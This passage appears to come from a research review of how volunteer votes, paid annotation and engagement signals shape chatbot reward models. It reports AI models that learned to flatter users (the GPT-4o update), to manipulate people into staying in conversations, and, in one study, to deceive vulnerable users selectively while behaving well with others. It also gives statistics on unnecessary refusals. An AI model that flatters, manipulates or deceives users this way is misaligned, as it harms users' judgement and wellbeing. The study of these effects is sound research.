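There is some evidence that the labels changed the reward models. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision". Both moved towards a middle position set by the labels, and labels from a different group of people might have set a different one.

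Whether reward models learn these differences probably depends most on which value is involved. Few preference pairs involve weighing love against freedom, so a reward model has little information about that choice beyond what its base model already contains. It has more information about refusals, because they come up often in Arena's pairs and voters react to them strongly.

Malik and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Four reward models in Skywork's second series, built on Llama and Qwen models of different sizes, scored between 92.2% and 96.7% on safety, so changing the base model moved the score by less than five points. Two reward models built on the same base, Llama-3.2-3B, but trained on different data were 84 points apart. In maths, however, the base model mattered far more than the data when Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference datasets.

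The main difficulty for a game could be collecting enough labels. GameLabel-10K has just under 10,000, fewer than the smallest dataset Christian and colleagues tried. A text dataset of that size might be enough to change how a reward model treats refusals, if players saw plenty of them, but it probably wouldn't change what the model ranks as the greatest thing ever.

The base model also complicates comparisons between image reward models. PickScore was trained on preferences from Pick-a-Pic's unpaid users and the *ImageReward* model on preferences from paid annotators, so the two might well score a gory picture differently. But PickScore is built on CLIP and the *ImageReward* model on BLIP, a different system for matching pictures with text, so the base models could cause the difference as easily as the labels could. HPS v2 is a fairer match for PickScore because it was trained on paid raters'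 preferences and is also built on CLIP. Its raters still judged different pictures for different prompts, so comparing those two wouldn't isolate the effect of pay either.

### Overruling the voters

Flipping labels is easy once someone knows which ones to flip. Movva and colleagues' software found the refusal feature automatically, but the researchers themselves decided that it marked a fault in the data rather than a legitimate taste. Few people would object to that decision for toxic requests. However, the same method would work just as well on votes for jokes, blunt opinions or one side of a political argument.

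Whether the voters were wrong depends, as in Coyne's distinction, on whether they were standing in for the designers or showing what the public likes. If they were showing what the public likes, flipping a vote adds a preference to the dataset that nobody expressed. Deleting the pair would avoid this, but it would only remove evidence for the unsafe answer, whereas flipping also adds evidence for the refusal.

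The distinction matters more for rankings than for training. Movva and colleagues applied the same correction to the votes that rank chatbots on Arena, and the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their contests, and a 112-point lead raises that to about 66%.

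These large changes suggest that the original ranking penalised models for declining requests they should have declined. But a leaderboard is supposed to show what its voters prefer, and the corrected version instead shows roughly which model people would prefer if they approved of appropriate refusals.

Developers can also use another AI model to identify doubtful labels. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to score both responses in every pair from five public preference datasets. In four of the datasets, the model's scores matched the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The exception was a dataset about code, where one response often has an obvious fault. The researchers then combined the five datasets, leaving out pairs with poor prompts or doubtful choices. The combined dataset was 30% smaller than the best of the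 original five, and chatbots tuned on it did better on key benchmarks.

Those benchmarks mostly tested knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, where fewer wrong labels should help. They don't measure how the filter affected judgments of taste. When a reward model disagrees with a person about which of two poems is better, the person may not be mistaken, in which case the filter would replace their taste with that of whoever trained the reward model. None of the five datasets consists of volunteer votes like Arena's, where replacing people's tastes could do the most damage.

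### Giving votes different weights

A less drastic approach keeps every vote but gives some more weight. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn how much each vote should count. Several of the researchers work at Arena, and most of the experiments used Arena votes.

Ordinary training treats every pair alike. Driss and colleagues multiply the loss for each pair by a weight, w, and minimise

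w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + …

A pair with a weight of 2 counts as much as two ordinary pairs, and one with a weight of 0 has no effect. Weights can't be negative, so this method can ignore a vote but, unlike flipping, can't reverse it.

To find the weights, the developer needs a small set of trusted comparisons, called the target set. All weights start at 1. The program trains the reward model for a while and measures its loss on the target set. It then works backwards through the training steps to calculate how that loss would have changed if each vote had counted slightly more. It raises the weights of votes that would have reduced the loss, lowers the weights of those that would have increased it, and repeats the process.

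In the main test, the reward model learned from 155,577 Arena votes, and the target set consisted of comparisons in science, maths and coding that qualified annotators or automatic checks had labelled. With equal weights, the model's loss on new comparisons of this kind was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by scoring both responses equally. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557, and the average probability that the model gave to the right choice rose from about 52% to 57% (using the geometric mean, which corresponds to the loss). In the paper's comparison with rival methods, the loss with learned weights was slightly worse, at 0.578, but the best rival's was higher still, at 0.619.

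The improvement is real, but much of it may be in correctness rather than values, because many of the target questions had right answers. Driss and colleagues did not use safety or refusals as a target.

The researchers also tested the method on dishonest votes by mixing in up to 10,000 that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the results. In almost every mixture, weighting restored the performance lost to these votes. The troll filters check a user's record, but this method weights each vote by its effect on the target set, so it can work on a site where each person casts only a few votes. It could also help against gaslight trolls, who defeated those filters, if the developer's target set included correctly labelled examples of the messages these trolls lie about.

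Learned weights also made AI-generated labels more useful. Driss and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the pairs that Arena's visitors had voted on, and its choices matched theirs 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human votes brought no benefit when labels and votes counted equally, but with learned weights the mixture did better than the human votes alone.

The main drawbacks are the computing time and trusted labels the method requires. The program has to train the reward model repeatedly, and the method gave the best results for the computing time used only after at least four full rounds. Developers can reduce the computing time by learning the weights with a small model and reusing them for a larger one, which worked for models up to 14 times the size. They can also learn a simple rule that predicts a vote's weight from the text of the prompt and the two responses,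 and apply it to new votes.

The main test used 6,796 trusted comparisons as the target set, but a developer could have trained on those directly. Driss and colleagues compared the options using about 33,000 Arena votes and got the best results by keeping 250 trusted comparisons as the target set and adding the rest to the training data.

With this method, the developer chooses a target set instead of having someone mark individual votes as wrong. If the target set comes from paid experts, votes that don't help predict the experts' choices lose influence, which may include a visitor's vote for the funnier answer. If it came from players of a comedy game, the same program would give votes for jokes more influence. This is arguably more honest than calling votes noise, because the developer has to state whose preferences the model is meant to serve. But the prediction rule could learn to discount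 a whole type of vote, including votes from future visitors.

Selecting data can also introduce an unintended preference. When Driss and colleagues tried older methods that keep only the most useful votes, the strictest settings tended to keep votes for longer responses. They suspect that reward models trained on these votes used length as a shortcut.

### Learning more than one taste

Flipping and weighting still produce a single score for each response. If two crowds want different things, a developer could instead train a reward model that gives different scores for different people.

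Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried this with a formula that separates what people share from what is personal:

score for person u = e · V(w + dᵤ)

Here e is a list of numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and response. V turns these into a few basic scores, w holds the weights that everyone shares, and dᵤ is person u's departure from those weights. Suppose one of the basic scores measured formality. If its shared weight were +0.2 and one person's departure were −0.5, that person's total weight would be −0.3. Formality would then lower a response's score for that person but raise it for most people. If every departure is zero, the result is an ordinary reward model.

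The method worked when Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 artificial users with known tastes, many of them opposed, who judged the same responses. In one test, a single shared score predicted 52% of the users' choices, while personal scores predicted 91%.

For real people, tailoring the model to each person didn't improve its predictions. In Community Alignment, the model predicted about 67% of choices correctly, 3 percentage points more than the reward model it was built on, but its accuracy was practically the same when the researchers set everyone's personal departures from the shared score to zero. This was true even among people with at least 250 comparisons each. For newcomers, a personal score based on five comparisons was about a percentage point less accurate than the shared score, and even 50 comparisons brought no gain. The result was the same in PRISM.

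An earlier method, LoRe, had seemed to predict individual preferences with about 98% accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues traced much of its success to a formatting error in the published code, which stored the rejected responses as lists. This gave them brackets and quotation marks that the chosen responses lacked, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. Correcting the error reduced LoRe's accuracy to 59%.

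People in these datasets may still want different things. When the researchers planted an artificial disagreement in PRISM's data, the model detected it, and accuracy on the planted preference rose from 54% to 83%. But a model of this kind might miss weaker or more complicated differences, particularly if the underlying reward model doesn't represent them.

Movva and colleagues did get a small gain on Community Alignment by personalizing only one feature. They first measured which features annotators disagreed about most, and found that preferences for paragraphs versus bulleted lists varied almost twice as much between people as preferences about any other feature. They then adjusted only that weight for each person. After 16 conversations, this improved predictions by up to 1.1%. They chose formatting partly because it is harmless. A chatbot that learned each user's politics in the same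 way could end up telling people only what they already believe, so Movva and colleagues propose that developers decide in advance which differences a model may adapt to.

Personal scores look even less practical for most volunteer data, since an Arena visitor who votes three times gives a model almost nothing to learn from. A developer could instead fit one adjustment for each source. Arena's adjustment would then draw on more than 150,000 votes, which should make a preference as strong as its voters' dislike of refusals easy to detect. This would keep the two crowds' preferences separate instead of averaging them. The developer would still have to choose which set of scores to use for someone who belongs to neither crowd.

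## What does a chatbot learn when engagement is the label?

A chatbot learns to produce whatever its developer counts as engagement, and different measures can lead to opposite habits. Selecting for messages that got any reply made one chatbot more controversial, while selecting for messages that got a cheerful reply made it less so. Another chatbot learned to end conversations too early, because its users had often put hearts on goodbyes. Most of the people who supplied these labels were chatting rather than trying to judge anything, and the developers recorded what they did.

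### How behaviour becomes a label

Chai Research runs an app where people chat for entertainment with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe three ways to label a chatbot's message by what the user did next.

The simplest label counts a chatbot message as good if the user sent at least K more messages after it. If a conversation contains ten chatbot messages and K is 2, the first eight count as good and the last two as bad. Another label counts a message as bad if the user pressed the app's retry button, which replaces the message with a new one. The app also asks users to rate 5% of messages from one to four stars, but 84% of the ratings are four stars, so a top rating provides little information.

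These labels apply to single messages instead of pairs, so the reward model doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. It estimates the probability, p, that a message will get a good label, and training minimises

loss = −log p if the label is good, or −log(1 − p) if it is bad

Suppose the model predicts a 0.9 probability that the user will carry on after a message. The loss is 0.11 if the user carries on and 2.30 if the user leaves. Someone who leaves because dinner is ready produces the same label as someone who leaves out of boredom. And since the user usually saw only one message, the label can't show whether they would have preferred another.

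### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had trained further on novels. In most tests, the reward model picked the best of four candidate messages. Selecting messages this way made the average conversation up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot and no reward model. The tests of conversation length usually lasted about twelve hours and included both new and existing users.

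A longer test followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. It compared reward models that predicted different labels.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most improved user retention least. Avoiding messages that users wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much as that label did. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

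Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. They didn't measure what the selected messages said, whether the messages were true or safe, or how people felt afterwards. Their results show that a reward model can learn to hold people's attention, but not what values it learned.

### Replies and joyful replies

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot had sent to members of the public, including many trolls. They trained a separate classifier to predict each kind of label, used it to pick the best of 20 candidate responses, and examined what the selected responses were like.

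The table shows how crowdworkers judged the selected responses against BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons the selected responses won minus the percentage they lost.

| Response selected because the user was likely to… | Controversial | Unfriendly | Lead over ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no selection) | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| reply at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
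| reply with at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 |
| reply positively, with at least 5 words | 9.5% | 6.0% | +6.5 |
| reply joyfully, with at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

Pang and colleagues suggest that the first of these labels rewarded provocation. It counts a furious reply as much as a delighted one, so a chatbot can score well by provoking people. The joy label avoids this by counting a reply only if another model classifies it as joyful. The first label was associated with nearly three times as many controversial messages as the joy label, although both could pass for measures of whether people enjoyed the conversation.

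The language model GPT-3.5 judged which responses were controversial or unfriendly, and it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time. The sample size is a bigger concern, since the percentages appear to come from only about 200 responses per row. At that size, the rise from 17% to 24.5% could just about be chance, but the gap between 24.5% and 8.5% is much too large to be. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two labels teach different behaviour than it is that rewarding replies makes a chatbot worse.

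A low rate of controversial messages isn't always good either. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids them might also avoid serious conversations, for instance about social injustice.

### Staying without enjoying it

People may also stay in a conversation because they are curious, annoyed or too polite to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 paid participants chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which they could leave or carry on. When the bot politely said goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6. When it pretended to grab them by the arm, they still sent 1.6.

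The extra messages were associated with curiosity and anger, but not with enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which someone kept talking after a manipulative farewell. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to go. A label based on whether the user replied would count all of these farewells as successes.

Some companion apps already try to keep users from leaving. In one audit, researchers said goodbye 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, the bot tried to keep the user there after 37% of goodbyes on average, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The audit can't show whether the bots learned this from engagement labels, their instructions or fiction in their training data. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had published its method of training on engagement. That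 counts against a simple link between such training and these tactics, although Chai may have changed its method before the audit.

Labels based on conversation length could reward worrying messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. These messages may not have caused people to keep talking, but a reward model trained on conversation length in logs like these could still give high scores to declarations of love and claims of sentience.

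Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, tested several engagement signals on simulated users before trying a new version of the chatbot on real ones. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. Choosing responses that drew long messages increased signs of distress by 2.4 percentage points and lowered the predicted chance that users would return. The simulated users also dwelt on their problems.

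Choosing responses that users would agree with achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the company got from combining 26 signals. Zhu and colleagues regard this as flattery. Signs of distress fell, but users wrote shorter messages, and the researchers think users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. The combination of 26 signals increased appreciation and positive feelings without significantly changing distress. In a live test, a chatbot trained towards the combined score brought more users back.

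People may return to a chatbot whether or not doing so is good for them. Zhu and colleagues argue that patients have to return to a mental health chatbot to benefit from it. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used companion chatbots intensively tended to continue, and that this sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being later. That study was observational, so it can't rule out other causes.

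### Hearts and goodbyes

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a more deliberate signal. People who talk to Meta's AI assistant can put a heart on a message, but do so for only about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then trained a chatbot on a mixture of this reward model and two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, that they had trained on annotators' choices. They varied the weight on hearts and kept the other two weights fixed.

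| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. But the chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tried to end conversations for no reason. When one user kept typing gibberish, it said goodbye each time. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training on Chai's continuation label would have discouraged goodbyes, because that label counts a message as bad if the user leaves after it.

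Training on the hearts also led the reward model to penalize some correct refusals, much as Arena's votes did. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

The drop in helpfulness doesn't necessarily mean that users and annotators want different things. Han and colleagues found that hearts generally aligned with helpfulness but conflicted with safety. The amount of training is limited, so adding any third goal would leave less of it for the first two.

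Meta took another approach with the AI characters that people chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers wanted engagement but found users' behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward. Instead, trained annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were. The developers also predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but they used these predictions only to help select training examples.

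Seven of the eight versions that Meta released this way increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged. The other version had the highest win rate of all on user traffic, with the reward model scoring its responses above the previous version's in 71% of cases, but its engagement with real users fell by 2.9% on the same measure. It also used far too many emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the chatbot beyond the range where the reward model's scores were reliable, and now aim for a win rate of about 60%.

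Over fifteen versions, unnecessary refusals on user traffic fell from more than 20% to less than 5%, preachy responses became less common, and the share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The annotators' instructions probably explain much of this, since Meta asked them to flag unnecessary refusals. So a developer can get a chatty, permissive character by instructing trained annotators to favor it.

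### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update caused the model to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem.

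OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report how much each change contributed. The episode is good evidence that thumbs-up data can be dangerous when combined with other changes, but we can't tell from it how much flattery that data would have caused alone.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used before release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. A model that has learned to please the people who click will look better on a test that counts their clicks.

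Williams and Carroll had described a more extreme version of this danger five months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, a pattern that an average over all users could easily hide.

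After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even if users seemed to like the model. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try certain models early. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But long-term measures can also reward flattery, which was a good way to increase predicted retention in Slingshot's simulations.

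OpenAI kept trying to learn from users, and there are richer signals than a thumbs-up. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained models on what users wrote next, such as a correction or clarification. This improved how well they followed instructions, even when the conversations hadn't been cleaned up. But users' follow-up messages could still reward evasive or misleading answers, according to the paper.

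### Do paid raters reward flattery too?

People say they want honesty from AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. In practice, people can still be tempted to reward other qualities, even when they are paid for their ratings.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 paid participants from Prolific. In one, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which most people would think they were wrong, then read a chatbot's response. In the other, they discussed a real conflict with a chatbot. In both experiments, people rated the flattering chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Flattery also made them less willing to apologise or make amends,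 by 28% in the imagined conflict and 10% in the real one.

Participants in the first experiment favoured flattery even though they were only imagining the conflict, which suggests that people don't need the personal stake Arena's voters have. In the second experiment, though, Cheng and colleagues had told the non-flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being flattered.

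Another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), included a neutral option. 500 people talked briefly to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

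There seems to be a limit to how much flattery people want. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants didn't like a chatbot with extra flattery any more than the ordinary version, and if anything liked it less. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o. The paper suggests that AI companies may already have adjusted their models to roughly the level of flattery users like. If so, adding more would put people off, and removing some might too.

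Existing preference datasets also suggest that paid and unpaid raters both reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user made a contested moral or interpersonal claim, HH-RLHF's paid workers favoured the more agreeable response by 14.7 percentage points and Arena's unpaid voters favoured it by 19.6. The two groups differed much more over plainly unjustified claims, but the paid datasets also differ from each other, and Reddit's unpaid voters liked critical replies. Whether raters are paid is therefore a poor predictor of how much their labels will reward flattery.

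Flattery can enter training even when no person supplies the labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write marking guidelines for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small chatbot using an AI judge that applied them. The guideline for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". Across 20 such values, versions trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for versions trained to show its opposite. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause flattery, while values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, a paid annotator given the supportiveness guideline would have a good reason to reward flattery, whatever they preferred themselves.

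One way to reduce this risk while keeping useful feedback is to consider what the user can judge. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which tested a small model that learns from users' reactions, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. By this standard, a thumbs-up for a program that runs would count, but a thumbs-up for being told that you were right in an argument with your sister would not.

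## Is entertainment the cause of the differences?

Entertainment may be part of the cause, but the existing datasets can't show how large a part. Arena's votes differ from paid labels in who gave them, what those people asked, which responses they saw and what instructions they had. Each of these differences can change which responses are rated higher, whether or not people are rating for fun.

| | Arena | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
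|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Visitors who chose to use the site | Fewer than 150 paid workers | 1,500 paid participants | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries |
| Prompts | Whatever visitors wanted to ask | Requests for help, and attempts to provoke harmful answers | Mostly values and controversies | Set prompts and the annotators' own |
| Responses | From two models picked at random | From Anthropic's models | From 21 models, limited to about 50 words | Mostly from one model, asked for diverse values |
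| Instructions | Hardly any | Pick the more helpful response or, in another part, the more harmful one | Give your own opinion | Give your own opinion |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, ranked the models in PRISM and in Arena's data by the same method. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and open models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. The researchers suggested that the prompts, the diversity of the people or their incentives might be responsible. Only the incentives relate to pay or fun, and the comparison couldn't separate their effect from those of the other two.

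### Who takes part

People who do the same task for the same pay still disagree, and age seems to matter more than politics or ethnicity. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie.

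The researchers ranked 28 models for each group of participants. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the same age groups in Britain, it came second and tenth.

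A website with mostly young visitors could therefore produce different votes from a paid panel of all ages, even if everyone had the same reason for taking part. But the changes in rank probably make the disagreement look larger than it is. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small shift in votes could move one of them several places. Prolific's own account of the project, *HUMAINE*, acknowledges that the demographic differences weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

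HUMAINE also reveals little about the gap over refusals. When participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of their answers were ties, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to judge safety.

Prolific argues that open voting sites probably overrepresent tech-savvy users. This is plausible, but Prolific sells access to paid participants, so it benefits if people believe this. HUMAINE had no unpaid group, so it couldn't test whether such users vote differently.

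Arena's visitors also differ from one another in their tastes. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a statistical model to about 115,000 Arena votes. They used it to predict how often people would prefer a response picked from ten AI models to the response from the best single one. The predicted rate was 54% when the pick was based on the prompt alone, and 65% when it was also based on the user's tastes.

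These predictions are based on tastes that the statistical model inferred, and there is some reason to doubt them. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal scores did not make real people's choices easier to predict, though they studied the paid annotators of PRISM and Community Alignment.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) appears to show even more disagreement. It ranked the AI models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with one rating method and only 0.04 with another. But the average user had submitted just 59 different prompts, and there were 20 models to rank. With so few votes, two people with identical tastes could easily get very different rankings, so chance may explain much of the apparent disagreement.

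There is also some evidence that whole groups of voters disagree. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that different groups on Arena can favour opposite models in the same match-up. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues that Arena's votes are too varied for its overall ranking to represent opinion around the world.

All of these Arena users were unpaid and used the same website. If they disagree this much with one another, a change in the mix of visitors could change Arena's results even if people's reasons for visiting stayed the same. Fradkin and colleagues point out that the votes depend on people's decisions to use Arena and then to vote. Someone who gets a good answer and leaves without voting doesn't affect the data.

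### What they ask about

PRISM is close to an experiment on prompts, because the same people chatted under three different instructions. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that represented their values, and two about something controversial. Participants tended to talk about recipes, travel and popular culture when they could choose any topic, and about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked for something controversial.

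The prompts affected which models people liked. Kirk and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while the reverse was true of Claude 2. The participants and their pay were the same throughout, so neither explains the difference.

Differences in prompts don't explain every disagreement, though. The researchers also found clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people, who still differed in which responses they preferred. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

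On Arena, prompts also determine who votes on what, because visitors only judge responses to their own requests. Only about 1% of response pairs differed in offensiveness, and in those pairs voters usually chose the more offensive response. Many of those votes presumably came from people who had asked for something offensive. Visitors who dislike such content rarely ask for it, so they rarely get the chance to vote against it.

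HH-RLHF's workers also typed harmful requests, but because it was their job. A worker who tests a chatbot by asking how to pick a lock has no use for the answer, while a visitor who asks the same thing probably wants to know. The two could agree on what chatbots should refuse and still choose different responses.

This may account for much of the gap over refusals and offensive content. Fun could still play a part, since some visitors may type outrageous prompts to amuse themselves. But that would change which questions people ask, and the same visitors might judge someone else's conversation the same way a paid worker would.

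### Which responses they see

PRISM and Community Alignment gave their paid annotators the same instruction, but Movva and colleagues found that the two datasets capture different kinds of preference. This is probably because their responses offered different choices, and people can only express a preference if the responses give them a choice.

Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, tested how much the responses matter by holding almost everything else fixed. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate responses:

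- several responses sampled independently from one model, Llama 3.3 70B
- PRISM's original responses, from 21 models
- responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together after being told to represent diverse values.

An AI judge then labelled all three sets, always choosing the response that better matched a particular value, such as respect for religion and tradition. The researchers therefore knew the judge's preference, and it was the same for all three sets. They trained chatbots on the labels and checked whether the trained chatbots expressed the value more strongly than the originals.

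Chatbots trained on either of the first two sets won only about half of these comparisons, so they had learned almost nothing. Those trained on the deliberately varied responses won roughly 70% to 90%. The judge's preference was strong and perfectly consistent, but chatbots could hardly learn it from the usual responses because the judge seldom had a traditional one to choose. When models wrote four responses to an everyday prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking for diversity raised this to 60%.

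Many people do want such responses. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the values in the 21 models' English responses matched the preferences of only 41% of participants.

Arena pairs two randomly chosen models, so one may refuse a request that the other accepts. Community Alignment took most of its responses from a single model, so its annotators probably had fewer chances to vote for or against a refusal. PRISM is a fairer comparison because it also used many models. Its participants disliked refusals too, though less strongly than Arena's voters did.

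Length may also matter. PRISM told the models to use no more than 50 words, whereas the average response in Fradkin and colleagues' Arena data is 800 tokens, or several hundred words. A joke that takes up half of a 50-word answer could annoy someone who would enjoy it in a longer one.

The choice of responses shown to people explains why some preferences never appear in a dataset, but it explains less well why two groups react in opposite ways to a feature both saw. Arena's voters usually chose the more offensive response and PRISM's participants usually rejected it, so a shortage of offensive responses can't be the whole reason for the difference.

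### What they are told to do

Detailed instructions can largely replace people's own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups that all judged the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second group said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

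| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Röttger and colleagues assigned the groups at random, so the guidelines must have caused the much higher agreement. The people who received the guidelines presumably disagreed about hatefulness as much as everyone else, but their labels no longer reflected that disagreement.

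A paid label can record the employer's policy instead of the annotator's taste. Developers often write their own answers and check annotators' work against them. Coyne regards this as a clear sign that developers want annotators to extend the developers' judgement to new cases. An annotator who wants to keep the job then has a good reason to apply the policy, whatever they think of it.

Paid annotation is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of fun. If players choose a joke and paid annotators reject it, fun may not have changed anyone's taste. The annotators might have liked the joke too, but followed guidelines to choose a serious answer.

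The policy can also encourage or discourage refusals. HH-RLHF's instructions to pick out the more harmful response probably favoured refusals, whereas Meta told the annotators of its AI characters to flag unnecessary ones. Both groups were paid, so pay by itself doesn't make annotators cautious.

This explanation works better for companies' private data than for the public datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment asked for personal opinions, and HH-RLHF largely let workers decide what counted as harmful. In the hate speech experiment, a short definition did not increase agreement, so people probably rely on their own views when a word such as "harmful" is left undefined.

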